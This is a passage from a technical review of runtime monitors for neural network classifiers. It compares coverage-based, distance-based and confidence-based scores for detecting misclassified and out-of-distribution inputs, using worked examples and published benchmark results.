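Here $z$ is the input's normalised feature vector, $d$ is the number of features, $V_d$ is a constant and $\eta$ is the share of the class that lies within distance $r_c$. The density of the predicted class gives an absolute score, and comparing it with the density of the strongest competing class gives a relative one. The relative score is similar to the trust score because the ratio of the two densities depends only on the ratio of the two distances. The method also accounts for how common each class is in the training data.

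Li and colleagues tested the combined score on six image and text benchmarks, each with clean, corrupted and adversarial inputs. They ranked the inputs with it and with 23 other methods, then compared how early misclassified inputs appeared in each ranking. The combined score came first in 14 of the 18 cases and second in the other four. It was meant to choose which test inputs people should label first, so the experiment did not set a threshold for rejecting outputs. Unlike many tests of distance scores, the experiment measured success by the network's errors, whether or not the inputs were OOD.

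## Where coverage and distance monitors agree, disagree and both fail

Pattern and box monitors come mainly from researchers in formal methods, while Mahalanobis distance comes from machine learning. In their 2023 tutorial, Cheng and colleagues find that the two groups design similar monitors but draw the boundary around normal features differently. One monitor can therefore flag an input that the other accepts, even when both use the same features, and there are some errors that neither detects.

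### Coverage monitors as distance tests

A pattern monitor with tolerance $\gamma$ accepts an output if the input's on/off pattern $p$ differs in at most $\gamma$ bits from some stored pattern of the predicted class:

$$\min_{p' \in Z_c^0} H(p, p') \le \gamma$$

This is a nearest-neighbour test that counts differing bits instead of measuring the distance between feature values.

Counting the bits that differ between two activation patterns is a reasonable way to compare inputs in a ReLU network. The network applies the same linear function to all inputs with the same pattern. With one hidden layer, its matrix is $W_2 D W_1$, where $D$ is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for every neuron that is on and a 0 for every neuron that is off. Switching one neuron adds or removes a single term, the product of its outgoing and incoming weights. *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution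 detection* (2026) uses this property to combine patterns with boxes, grouping the training data by the Hamming distance between patterns.

A box tests the range of each feature separately, and it too can be written as a distance. Lukina, Schilling and Henzinger (2020), in *Into the Unknown*, define

$$d(x) = \max_i \frac{|x_i - c_i|}{r_i}$$

where $c$ is the centre of a cluster of training features and $r_i$ is half the width of its box in dimension $i$. If the centre is in the middle of the box, inputs inside the box have a distance of at most 1. A distance of 1.3 means that some feature is 30% further from the centre than the edge of the box is. The threshold starts at 1, and the monitor raises it when a person's labels show that too many rejections were wrong. The researchers also tried ordinary straight-line distance, but it worked poorly because neurons have different scales. Henzinger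 and colleagues had the same problem when they replaced boxes with balls, which have the same radius in every dimension.

A box is also similar to a Z-score test, which accepts an input if every feature lies within a set number of standard deviations of its mean, such as three. Unlike a box, this test assumes that each feature follows a bell curve, and it can reject inputs from its own training data. If 40 features were independent and followed bell curves, about 10% of ordinary inputs would fall outside at least one three-standard-deviation limit. Cheng and colleagues describe a version by Hashemi and colleagues that allows a few violations before rejecting an input.

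All these monitors are one-class classifiers. They learn a region of feature space from normal examples alone and reject whatever falls outside it. Many methods published as OOD detectors work the same way, including the neuron activation coverage of Liu and colleagues. They differ mostly in the shape of the region.

### Two neurons, three inputs

Suppose a layer has two neurons, and five training images of one class produce the features (1, 1), (2, 2), (3, 3), (4, 5) and (5, 4). Each neuron has a mean of 3, a variance of 2 and a range of 1 to 5. The covariance is 1.8, so the two neurons usually rise and fall together.

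The network assigns three new inputs to this class, with features (1.5, 4.5), (5.6, 5.6) and (3, 3). It misclassifies the input at (3, 3). The next table compares four monitors, each with the tightest limits that still accept all five training images.

| Monitor | Accepts | (1.5, 4.5) | (5.6, 5.6) | (3, 3), misclassified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On/off pattern | both neurons on | accept | accept | accept |
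| Box | both values from 1 to 5 | accept | reject | accept |
| Straight-line distance to the mean | up to 2.83 | 2.12, accept | 3.68, reject | 0, accept |
| Mahalanobis distance | up to 1.92 | 4.74, reject | 1.89, accept | 0, accept |

The squared Mahalanobis distance divides the squared displacement in each direction by the variance in that direction. The variance is 3.8 along the diagonal, where both neurons rise together, and 0.2 across it, where one rises as the other falls. The point (1.5, 4.5) is displaced by −1.5 and 1.5, entirely across the diagonal, so its distance is $\sqrt{4.5/0.2} = 4.74$. The point (5.6, 5.6) is displaced by 2.6 in both neurons, entirely along the diagonal, so its distance is $\sqrt{13.52/3.8} = 1.89$.

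Straight-line distance agrees with the box and disagrees with the other distance measure, Mahalanobis distance. The nearest-neighbour monitor from the previous section would agree with Mahalanobis distance on these inputs because it divides every feature vector by its length. After that division, (5.6, 5.6) is identical to (1, 1), but (1.5, 4.5) still points in an unusual direction.

A coverage-based monitor can also reject (1.5, 4.5) if its region fits the data more closely. Two boxes, one around the first three training images and one around the last two, would both exclude it. An octagon would exclude it too, because it also limits the sum and difference of each pair of neuron values. In training, the difference between the two values stayed between −1 and 1, but here it is −3. The tighter fit takes more computing. In the MNIST test by Henzinger and colleagues, octagons at one layer took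 121 seconds, while boxes at four layers took 2 seconds.

The right decision on (5.6, 5.6) depends on the input that produced it. If the input is a high-contrast photograph of a familiar object and the network classifies it correctly, the box raises a false alarm. If the input belongs to a new class that activates both neurons strongly, Mahalanobis distance misses an error.

### Inputs that share the same features

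The misclassified input at (3, 3) has exactly the same features as a training image, so any region that accepts that image also accepts the input.

This limit applies to every monitor that reads only one layer. If $h(x)$ is the layer's output and $h(x) = h(x')$, any score computed from $h$ is the same for $x$ and $x'$. Using the predicted class does not help when the network also computes that class from $h$. If two such inputs show a cat and an aeroplane, the network predicts the same class for both, so at least one prediction is wrong, but the monitor must accept both or reject both.

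Real inputs rarely have identical features, but partial overlap causes the same problem. Suppose the network gets 20% of the inputs in a small region wrong, and their features don't distinguish them from the rest. The monitor can reject the region and discard four correct outputs for every error it catches, or accept the region and miss the errors. Wu and colleagues add boxes around misclassified training inputs, and their monitor would return "uncertain" where the two kinds of box overlap. This marks the region as risky but still treats all its inputs alike.

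An earlier layer may still separate inputs that a later one has merged. On MNIST, Henzinger and colleagues tried monitoring every combination of the last three hidden layers. When the network was trained on only a few classes, monitoring several layers together detected more than monitoring any single layer. With many classes, monitoring the last layer alone was good enough.

Feature-based detectors seem to score many in-distribution errors as normal. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) compares how well detectors separate OOD images from correctly classified in-distribution images and from misclassified ones. Two feature-based detectors, NNGuide and GRAM, did almost equally well in both comparisons. The paper treats this as a strength because it shows that they do more than find misclassified images. It also suggests that they score correct and incorrect in-distribution outputs similarly,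 which is a weakness in an error monitor.

### How much real features overlap

In the 2025 paper that also tested outlier exposure, Li and colleagues studied overlap between in-distribution and OOD features. They trained a network to 95% accuracy on the aeroplanes, cats and trucks of CIFAR-10, then tested it on images of dogs. In a two-dimensional plot of the features, the dogs lay almost entirely on top of the cats, and Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of 0.537, barely above chance. The network had only been trained to distinguish cats from aeroplanes and trucks, and features that do this can be much the same for dogs.

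Mahalanobis distance can perform poorly even when in-distribution and OOD features are separable, because it may barely use the difference between them. To check whether the features are separable, the researchers trained an "oracle", a linear classifier, on examples of both kinds and tested it on features it had not seen. They attribute the oracle's remaining error to indistinguishable features and call 1 minus its AUROC the irreducible error.

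They applied this test to four ImageNet networks, two ResNets and two vision transformers, with three OOD sets. They also computed Mahalanobis distance using only the directions in which the features vary most, which they found by running principal component analysis on in-distribution and OOD features together. They kept the leading 32, 64, 128 or 256 directions, whichever number gave the best AUROC. Using only these directions raised the AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. For the vision transformers, it closed nearly all of the gap between Mahalanobis distance and the oracle.

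Relative Mahalanobis distance, which is meant to cancel irrelevant directions without OOD data, did not achieve the same result. On ImageNet-OOD, a set of new classes, it improved the vision transformers' detection only slightly or made it worse.

The overlap shrinks slowly as networks get larger. The largest of twelve networks, a vision transformer (ViT-G/14) pre-trained on internet-scale data, still had an irreducible error above 5% on ImageNet-OOD, meaning that the oracle misranked more than one in 20 random pairs of an ImageNet photograph and a new-class one. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026) compared 21 detectors on several networks, using a newer set of hard new-class images. Scores from the Mahalanobis family were the best or within 2.3 points of the best for every network, but no combination of detector and network had an FPR95 below 64.4%. These results do not show how much of the failure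 came from overlap and how much from poorly chosen directions.

### Useful directions are hard to choose in advance

A calculation shows how much irrelevant directions can hide. Suppose OOD features have the same covariance as the training features, but their mean is shifted by $\delta$ standard deviations in one direction. A linear classifier that knows the direction has an AUROC of $\Phi(\delta/\sqrt{2})$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Mahalanobis distance over $d$ features has an AUROC of approximately

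$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\delta^2}{2\sqrt{d+\delta^2}}\right)$$

For a shift of 3 standard deviations, the linear classifier reaches 0.98. Mahalanobis distance reaches about 0.56 with 768 features, and about 0.76 with 32 features that include the shifted direction.

Balachandran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detectable*, proves that under these assumptions, the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance depends on the size of the shift but not on its direction. A monitor fitted only on in-distribution data has no information about which direction to favour. For a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-100, with CIFAR-10 images as OOD data, a linear classifier had an AUROC of 0.953, while Mahalanobis distance had 0.589 and nearest neighbours 0.635. For a vision transformer on the same data, the figures were 0.977, 0.919 and 0.889. Both networks' features contained the difference between the two datasets, but only the transformer's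 made it easy to detect without OOD examples.

Fitting the in-distribution data more closely can make detection worse. Li and colleagues gradually replaced the covariance matrix of a ResNet-50's features with the identity matrix, which turns Mahalanobis distance into straight-line distance. As the fit to the ImageNet features got worse, detection of ImageNet-OOD steadily improved. Balachandran attributes this to the extra weight that Mahalanobis distance gives to low-variance directions, which adds noise if OOD inputs differ mainly in high-variance directions. In the two-neuron example, the extra weight helped because (1.5, 4.5) stood out in the low-variance direction. In Balachandran's own tests, moving towards straight-line distance helped in four of the six settings listed.

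Examples of OOD data would reveal useful directions, but these may apply only to one source. Li and colleagues found that directions chosen for ImageNet-OOD improved its detection and made detection of two other OOD sets worse. Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty*, measured this effect on 11 ImageNet networks and six CIFAR-100 designs. They trained classifiers on in-distribution and OOD features, then tested them either on new images from the same OOD set or on an OOD set absent from training. For comparison, they used a distance score that needs no OOD data. The table gives the average AUROC:

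| Detector and test | ImageNet | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Distance score, no OOD data | 0.891 | 0.808 |
| Linear classifier, same OOD set | 0.989 | 0.945 |
| Linear classifier, unseen OOD set | 0.917 | 0.747 |
| Neural network, same OOD set | 0.991 | 0.942 |
| Neural network, unseen OOD set | 0.914 | 0.745 |

On CIFAR-100, a linear classifier trained on the wrong OOD sets did worse than the distance score, which used no OOD sets. On ImageNet, the classifier kept only a small part of its advantage over the distance score.

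Lee and Kang explain the loss geometrically. A linear classifier projects the data onto the direction in which its OOD examples differ from the training data. If a new OOD set is shifted by $\delta$ at an angle $\theta$ to that direction, the projected shift is only $\delta\cos\theta$. With all the features of the ImageNet networks, the average shift was 3.55 and the average cosine was 0.49, so the projected shift would be about 1.7. The gain of more than 10 points from choosing the right directions thus measures what a monitor loses by not knowing the OOD data, and a designer cannot expect to recover all of it.

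### Does a linear oracle bound every monitor?

Li and colleagues argue that no OOD detection method can reduce the error from indistinguishable features. This is true if the features are indistinguishable, but a linear classifier cannot establish that they are. Suppose in-distribution inputs have a single feature between −1 and 1, while half of the OOD inputs have a value of −5 and half have 5. Any linear score has an AUROC of 0.5, so the "irreducible" error would be 50%, even though distance from zero perfectly separates in-distribution inputs from OOD inputs.

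A linear oracle seems to be a good estimate for the layer it reads. In Lee and Kang's experiments, replacing it with a neural network changed the AUROC on the same OOD set by no more than 0.003. In Balachandran's comparison on 24 pairs of in-distribution and OOD data, neither Mahalanobis distance nor nearest neighbours beat a linear classifier on any pair. Mahalanobis distance did beat a linear oracle in one other test, 0.940 to 0.918, but the two read different inputs, so this is not a counterexample. These results don't limit how well a monitor could do by reading earlier layers or the image itself.

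The oracle also measures OOD detection rather than error detection. In Balachandran's tests, a linear classifier separated CIFAR-10 from STL-10 with an AUROC of 1.000, although the two data sets share nine of their ten classes. A monitor that made the same separation would reject every STL-10 image that the network classified correctly. The irreducible error likewise excludes mistakes on in-distribution inputs.

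Balachandran regards the gap that Li and colleagues found between the oracle and real detectors as an instance of the gap in these tests, but also shows that some apparent failures come from the benchmark. One document data set counted memos as OOD although the network and the monitor had both learned from them. Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.555, which rose to 0.937 after Balachandran removed the memos from the training data and retrained the network. The linear oracle scored 1.000 before the correction and 0.985 after it. A feature-based monitor may therefore score low because of overlapping features, irrelevant directions or a mistake in the test data, and only the first of these is a limit of the layer.

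### What each family catches and misses

| Input | Coverage-based monitors | Distance-based monitors |
|---|---|---|
| A feature is far outside its training range | Boxes reject it; on/off patterns may accept it | Absolute scores usually reject it, unless training data vary widely in that direction |
| Ordinary values form a new combination | A single box accepts it; patterns reject it only if the on/off combination is new | Mahalanobis distance rejects it if the combination is rare enough |
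| A new class has the features of a known class | Accept | Accept |
| An error lies between two known classes | Usually accept if the features are common in the predicted class | Relative scores may reject it; absolute scores usually accept it |
| An error lies among correct examples of the predicted class | Accept | Accept |
| The features are unusual but the output is correct | Often reject | Absolute scores often reject it |

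## Confidence scores and inputs that are familiar but ambiguous

When an input lies between two known classes, the network gives both classes similar logits, so a confidence score can catch the resulting errors. Coverage-based monitors and absolute distance scores usually accept such inputs. But when the goal is to detect OOD inputs, the same confidence score wrongly flags some familiar images because they are hard to classify.

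### Four scores from the same logits

Let $z_i$ be the logit of class $i$, $p_i$ its softmax output and $K$ the number of classes. Four common scores are:

- maximum softmax probability: $\max_i p_i$
- entropy: $-\sum_i p_i \log p_i$, which is 0 if one class has all the probability and $\log K$ if all classes are equal, so a high value means low confidence
- maximum logit: $z_{\max} = \max_i z_i$
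- energy: $E = -\log \sum_i e^{z_i}$, which monitors use with the sign reversed, so that a high value means the input looks normal

*Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings* (2019) proposed the maximum logit as a confidence score for networks with many classes, where similar classes overlap and split the softmax probability between them. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020) proposed an energy score in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*.

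The cat, dog and rabbit classifier from the first section produced logits of 2, 1 and 0. Suppose its final layer also took a third feature as input, with a weight of 1 in all three logits. Raising that feature from 0 to 10 would change the logits to 12, 11 and 10.

| Score | Logits 2, 1, 0 | Logits 12, 11, 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Entropy | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Maximum logit | 2 | 12 |
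| Negative energy | 2.41 | 12.41 |

Softmax keeps the differences between the logits and discards their common level. The other two scores keep the level, but they treat competition between classes differently. Let

$$r = \log \sum_i e^{z_i - z_{\max}}$$

This is 0 when one class dominates and $\log K$ when all classes are equal. The scores are then

$$\log \max_i p_i = -r, \qquad z_{\max}, \qquad -E = z_{\max} + r$$

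A high logit for a second class therefore lowers the maximum softmax, does not change the maximum logit and raises the negative energy. A clear picture of a cat, with logits of 12, 2 and 2, has a maximum softmax of 0.9999 and a negative energy of 12.00. A picture that could be a cat or a dog, with logits of 12, 12 and 2, has a maximum softmax of 0.50 but a negative energy of 12.69, so it counts as slightly more normal than the clear picture when scored by energy.

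The better sign of $r$ for OOD detection depends on the network. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Adaptive Top-K Logits Integration* (2025), the negative sign worked better for a ResNet-50d and the positive sign worked better for a MobileNetV3, while a Swin Transformer did best with the maximum logit alone.

### Why the discarded level matters more for OOD inputs

The level of the logits can indicate whether an input is familiar because of how networks learn. For a training image of class $y$, the usual loss pushes $z_y$ up in proportion to $1 - p_y$ and every other logit down in proportion to its own probability. If the logits are 2 for cat, 1 for dog and 0 for rabbit, and the label is "cat", the push is 0.33 upwards for cat, 0.24 downwards for dog and 0.09 downwards for rabbit. Liu and colleagues argue that training therefore lowers the energy of images like those in the training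 set. Training tends to have this effect but does not guarantee it, because the loss depends only on the softmax output, which is the same for logits of 2, 1, 0 and 12, 11, 10.

"Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection" gives an example in which a CIFAR-10 network assigned a maximum softmax value of 1.0 to a CIFAR-10 photograph and 0.99 to an SVHN house number. The negative energies were 11.19 and 7.11, which are much easier to separate. Using energy instead of softmax confidence reduced the average FPR95 over six OOD sets from 51.04% to 33.01%. The average AUROC rose only from 90.90% to 91.88%, and it fell on SVHN and Textures. Much of the gain was therefore specific to the 95% threshold.

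The level of the logits is less useful for detecting errors on familiar inputs. The chance that an answer $\hat{y}$ is correct is $P(\hat{y}|x)$, and training teaches the softmax output to approximate this probability. If the approximation were exact, the maximum softmax would be the ideal error score for in-distribution inputs, and the level of the logits would add nothing. This argument does not apply to an aeroplane, because the network only assigns probabilities to cat, dog and rabbit, and none of these is correct.

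Xia and Bouganis (2022), in *Augmenting Softmax Information for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Data*, trained a ResNet-50 on 200 ImageNet classes and used iNaturalist photographs of plants and animals as new-class inputs. Energy separated in-distribution images from OOD images better than the maximum softmax did. But it was no better at separating correctly classified in-distribution images from OOD images, and it was worse at separating correctly classified in-distribution images from misclassified ones. Its advantage came from giving misclassified in-distribution images higher scores, which improves OOD detection but makes errors harder to detect.

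### The 2016 baseline

Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, tested how well the maximum softmax probability detects misclassified inputs and, as a separate task, OOD inputs. The table gives some of their results. The confidence columns show the average maximum softmax probability for each kind of input.

| Training data | OOD inputs | AUROC, errors | AUROC, OOD | Confidence, errors | Confidence, OOD |
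|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | letters, photographs, noise | 0.97 | 0.91 | 86% | 89% |
| CIFAR-10 | scenes, noise | 0.93 | 0.96 | 80% | 74% |
| CIFAR-100 | scenes, noise | 0.87 | 0.90 | 66% | 63% |
| Film reviews | other reviews | 0.82 | 0.94 | 74% | 63% |
| 15 newsgroups | 5 other newsgroups | 0.89 | 0.75 | 53% | 65% |
| Words in newspaper text | words in blogs | 0.96 | 0.61 | 71% | 93% |

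The digit network was on average 86% confident when it was wrong, but the AUROC for detecting errors was 0.97 because it was usually more confident when it was right. On random noise its average confidence was 91%, and the AUROC for detecting the noise was 0.90. The confidence score is a poor estimate of the chance of being right, but it can still rank inputs well.

Neither errors nor OOD inputs were easier to detect in every case. The word tagger, which labels each word's part of speech, had the second-best result on errors and the worst on OOD inputs. However, words in a blog mostly have the same parts of speech as words in a newspaper, so the tagger may have labelled many of the accepted blog words correctly.

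Hendrycks and Gimpel defined the OOD detection task as separating OOD inputs from correctly classified in-distribution ones, so low confidence scores on misclassified in-distribution inputs did not count as false alarms. Neither this task nor their error detection task tested a single threshold on a mixture of all three groups.

### Making ambiguous images

Some familiar inputs fit more than one class, such as a handwritten digit that could be a 1 or a 7. Weiss, García Gómez and Tonella (2022), in *Generating and Detecting True Ambiguity*, call an input truly ambiguous if $P(c|x) > 0$ for more than one class $c$. This definition does not depend on the network, so a clear image isn't ambiguous even if a poorly trained network gives two classes equal scores for it.

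Ordinary test sets contain few ambiguous images. The researchers examined the 300 MNIST test images with the highest softmax entropy and selected only 18 as possibly ambiguous. The others were mostly unreadable or were clear digits that the network had trouble with. They therefore generated ambiguous images for MNIST and for Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing:

1. They took two classes at a time and trained an autoencoder on them. An autoencoder has an encoder that compresses an image, here to two numbers, and a decoder that rebuilds the image from those numbers.
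2. During training, another network called a discriminator pushed the compressed images of the two classes into separate clusters with a gap between them.
3. They picked points in the gap and decoded them, which produced images with features of both classes.
4. The discriminator estimated the probability of each class. For the test set, they kept an image only if the two probabilities differed by at most 0.25.

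Each autoencoder handles only two classes because, with all ten digits in one autoencoder, a path from the 0s to the 7s could pass through the 4s. The researchers generated 20,000 ambiguous training images and 10,000 ambiguous test images for each data set. They added the ambiguous training images to the ordinary ones so that the ambiguous test images would be in-distribution.

The networks then chose the more probable class for 53% of the ambiguous digits, but ranked it in their top two for 98%. For clothing, the figures were 51% and 94%. The clothing images are less realistic because many overlay two items, such as a shoe and a bag.

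### Which monitors detect ambiguity

The researchers tested 16 monitors on four network designs. Each monitor had to separate ordinary test images from ambiguous, adversarial, corrupted or invalid ones. The invalid images were digits given to a clothing network and clothing given to a digit network, so they were new-class inputs. The table shows AUROC for MNIST, then for Fashion-MNIST. The ensembles contained 20 networks, and the researchers did not test them on adversarial images.

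| Monitor | Ambiguous | Adversarial | Corrupted | Invalid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | 0.96, 0.91 | 0.79, 0.61 | 0.78, 0.71 | 0.79, 0.73 |
| Softmax entropy | 0.97, 0.92 | 0.79, 0.61 | 0.78, 0.72 | 0.79, 0.74 |
| Ensemble, average softmax | 0.97, 0.90 | – | 0.84, 0.75 | 0.85, 0.64 |
| Ensemble, disagreement | 0.84, 0.57 | – | 0.84, 0.76 | 0.88, 0.70 |
| Distance-based surprise | 0.48, 0.31 | 0.93, 0.85 | 0.87, 0.85 | 0.98, 0.90 |
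| Likelihood-based surprise | 0.17, 0.16 | 0.78, 0.75 | 0.73, 0.74 | 0.77, 0.86 |
| Mahalanobis surprise | 0.31, 0.32 | 0.94, 0.86 | 0.87, 0.83 | 0.98, 0.95 |
| Autoencoder | 0.62, 0.53 | 0.95, 0.80 | 0.84, 0.77 | 1.00, 0.49 |

Softmax scores were best at detecting ambiguity and usually worse at the other three tasks. Distance-based and Mahalanobis surprise showed the opposite pattern. The autoencoder monitor rejects images that it rebuilds badly. It recognised clothing almost perfectly but was at chance on digits, probably because an autoencoder trained on detailed pictures can also rebuild simple ones.

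All three surprise scores were below 0.5 on ambiguous images, so they tended to rate these images as less surprising than ordinary ones, probably because the training set contained thousands of similar generated images. Training on such images separates ambiguity from unfamiliarity, but it puts distance scores at a disadvantage. When digit networks were trained without ambiguous images, their top two predictions included the more probable class for only 64% of the ambiguous test images, so these images were probably unfamiliar to the networks as well. A distance score might detect more of them for these networks.

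The experiment also measures how well a monitor detects certain kinds of input, not errors. The networks chose the more probable class for about half of the ambiguous images, so a monitor that rejected all of them would discard roughly one correct output for every error it caught.

The results on adversarial images depend on the attack. An attack that changes an image just enough to cause an error tends to leave the maximum softmax low. Weiss and colleagues point out that a stronger attack can push the probability of the wrong class close to 100%, which would make softmax scores ineffective.

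### When uncertainty is a fault and when it is a merit

Ambiguity also occurs in ordinary photographs. In their 2025 paper on the limits of OOD detection, Li and colleagues used human annotations to find ImageNet pictures that show objects from several classes. They tested five networks, from a ResNet-18 to the large ViT-G/14. Uncertainty was much higher on these pictures than on other ImageNet pictures, and logit-based scores barely distinguished them from pictures of the new classes in ImageNet-OOD, with an AUROC of about 0.6.

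Uncertainty about familiar but ambiguous pictures is a fault in an OOD detector, which should accept them because they come from the same distribution as the training data. An error monitor, however, can use that uncertainty. If two labels are equally likely, even the best classifier is wrong half the time, so the monitor should reject its answer before rejecting one that is almost certainly right. Changing the score to make these pictures look familiar would improve the OOD result but let more errors through.

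Whether an answer to such a picture counts as an error can depend on which object the label names. If a photograph shows a desk with a keyboard on it and its ImageNet label is "desk", the answer "keyboard" counts as an error even though there is a keyboard in the picture. A test may therefore count some rejections as justified when they discard outputs that a user would accept.

Xia and Bouganis argue that confusing ambiguous inputs with OOD inputs may do no harm if the system should reject both. This holds when every rejection triggers the same fallback. Weiss and colleagues describe a cancer detector for which it does not:

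- If the scan shows an implant that is rare in the training data, a doctor can label it, and the developers can add it to the training set.
- If the scan is ordinary but contains too little information for a diagnosis, the system can report a probability, and the patient can decide about further tests.
- If the image isn't a scan at all, the system should refuse to answer.

A single confidence score cannot distinguish the scan with the implant from the ambiguous scan. More training data would help with the implant but not with the ambiguous scan, because the image itself lacks the information needed to interpret it.

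### Confident errors

A confidence score misses errors that receive a high score. It would miss some of these even if it equaled each output's true probability of being correct. Among 1,000 in-distribution outputs that each have a 99% chance of being correct, about ten will be wrong, and the score can't distinguish them from the rest.

New classes cause many more confident errors. Li and colleagues tested 14 ImageNet networks on three OOD sets. The maximum softmax had an average FPR95 of 66.5%, and the averages for the maximum logit, energy and entropy were all above 60%. Keeping the level of the logits helped on some datasets but not others. For a ResNet-50, replacing the maximum softmax with the maximum logit reduced FPR95 from 66.2% to 54.4% on Textures but raised it from 77.4% to 80.4% on ImageNet-OOD.

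Every score they tested performed at about chance level on "striped", one class of Textures. In a smaller experiment, they trained a network to distinguish cars from trucks and gave it pictures of dogs. The network confidently classified many of the dogs as trucks, and its confidence on dogs overlapped entirely with its confidence on real trucks. The cause is the same as in their dogs and cats experiment in the previous section.

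A high FPR95 is less worrying if the model's answers on the accepted inputs are correct. Li and colleagues also tested a language model that judges whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The maximum softmax accepted 95.6% of sentence pairs from SNLI, a data set based on image captions. SNLI uses the same three labels, so an error monitor should accept every pair the model judged correctly.

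Unusually large features can also produce confident errors. If the cat, dog and rabbit classifier received an input with features 20 and 10 instead of 2 and 1, its logits would be 20, 10 and 0. The maximum softmax would rise from 0.67 to 0.99995 and the negative energy from 2.41 to 20.00. By all four scores, this input would look more normal than the original, but a distance-based monitor would probably reject it.

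In *A Framework for Benchmarking Class-Out-of-Distribution Detection and Its Application to ImageNet*, Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023) measured how well 525 ImageNet networks detect new classes. For each network, they sorted the new classes into levels of difficulty by the network's average maximum softmax on each class, so the hardest level held the classes on which it was most confident. They then tested the network on other images from those classes. Detection performance fell from level to level and was close to chance at the hardest. This result follows partly from the sorting method, but it still shows how much a benchmark result depends on which new classes the researchers include.

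One of the new classes was the Viceroy butterfly, which looks almost the same as the Monarch, an ImageNet class. Every network classified more than half of the Viceroys as Monarchs. The two differ by a black line across the hindwing, but a network trained without Viceroys doesn't need that line to classify its training images.

Information from the features can expose some confident errors. Xia and Bouganis combine a softmax score $S_1$ with a feature-based score $S_2$, such as the sum of the absolute feature values:

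$$C = -(S_1^{\max} - S_1)\left(1 + e^{-b(S_2 - a)}\right)$$

The method sets $a$ three standard deviations below the average of $S_2$ on in-distribution data, and $b$ to 1 divided by the standard deviation. An input with a maximum softmax of 0.99 and an average $S_2$ has a combined score of −0.01. If $S_2$ is six standard deviations below average, the combined score falls to −0.21, the same as for an ordinary input with a maximum softmax of 0.80. For most familiar inputs the second factor is close to 1, so the softmax ranking of correct and incorrect answers hardly changes. In rejecting both errors and new-class inputs, the method matched or outperformed the maximum softmax across a wide range of data sets.

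### What ensembles add

A deep ensemble consists of several networks that start from different random weights and learn the same task. The system averages their softmax outputs. If $p_m$ is the output of network $m$, $\bar{p}$ the average of the $M$ outputs and $H$ the entropy, then

$$H(\bar{p}) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H(p_m) + I$$

The left side is the total uncertainty. The average entropy estimates aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from the data, as with an ambiguous image. The remainder $I$, called mutual information, measures how much the networks' predictions differ. It estimates epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of knowledge, so more training data could reduce it.

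Suppose two networks classify two images as cat or dog:

| | Network A (cat, dog) | Network B (cat, dog) | Total uncertainty | Average entropy | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous image | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |
| Unfamiliar image | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |

The average output is the same for both images, but disagreement separates them. In real networks, disagreement separates such images less cleanly. In the study of ambiguous images, disagreement still detected ambiguous digits with an AUROC of 0.84. For networks trained on clothing images, it was slightly worse at detecting invalid images than the maximum softmax of a single network.

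Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning*, argue that no uncertainty measure is best for every task. When a system rejects outputs to avoid a particular loss, the measure should match that loss. If the loss counts errors, the matching measure of total uncertainty is $1 - \max_i \bar{p}_i$, or one minus the maximum softmax score of the ensemble's averaged prediction. For OOD detection, mutual information performed best in their experiments. The same ensemble can therefore supply one score for detecting errors and another for detecting OOD inputs.

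How much an ensemble helps depends on the target. *probly* (Hofman, Damke and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 uncertainty methods, using a ResNet-50 for ImageNet. It measured error rejection by the accuracy of the accepted outputs, averaged as the share rejected rises from none to almost all. The other columns give AUROC for OOD detection.

| Method | Error rejection | Near-OOD | Far-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
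| Single network | 0.927 | 0.777 | 0.779 |
| Single network with temperature scaling | 0.914 | 0.788 | 0.803 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.935 | 0.783 | 0.820 |
| Credal relative likelihood | 0.927 | 0.806 | 0.827 |

The ensemble had the best error rejection, but it scored only 0.008 above the single network, and some of that gain may come from more accurate predictions rather than better confidence scores. Its largest improvement was on far-OOD images. The credal method, which represents uncertainty by a set of probability distributions, did not improve error rejection but was better than the ensemble on both kinds of OOD data. Temperature scaling, which divides the logits by a constant before softmax, improved OOD detection but made error rejection worse.

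Other recent comparisons find modest differences. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) reports that a five-network ensemble trained on records of intensive-care patients detected newborns with an AUROC of 0.752 using disagreement between the networks and 0.701 using the maximum softmax. In *Courtroom Analogy* (2026), a five-network ensemble for CIFAR-10 was slightly better than a specialised single network at detecting misclassified images (99.32 against 99.18), but clearly worse at detecting house numbers (84.77 against 91.58). The review *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) calls ensembles the de facto standard for estimating uncertainty, but says their advantage narrows once the individual networks are properly calibrated.

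Li and colleagues object to using epistemic uncertainty for OOD detection at all. As the training set grows, there is less doubt about which model is right, so plausible models disagree less, even though new classes still exist. They tested this with a classifier for aeroplanes, dogs and trucks that represented uncertainty about its final layer. With more training data, its OOD detection got worse and approached that of an ordinary network. The classifier used fixed features from another network, so the experiment does not show how quickly disagreement would shrink in full ensembles, whose members learn their own features.

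Disagreement also cannot reveal an error that all the networks share. Each of the 525 ImageNet networks classified most Viceroys as Monarchs, so any two of them must have mistaken some of the same butterflies for Monarchs.

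## What benchmarks show when monitors are scored on errors

AUROC can measure how well a score ranks correct outputs above wrong ones, but it does not depend on how many outputs are wrong. Several benchmarks instead use the area under the risk–coverage curve (AURC), where coverage means the acceptance rate. AURC depends on both the ranking and the network's error rate.

### The area under the risk–coverage curve

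Suppose a monitor accepts outputs in order of their score, starting with the highest. After it has accepted $k$ of $n$ outputs, let $R_k$ be the share of those $k$ that are wrong. AURC is the average of these error rates, so lower is better:
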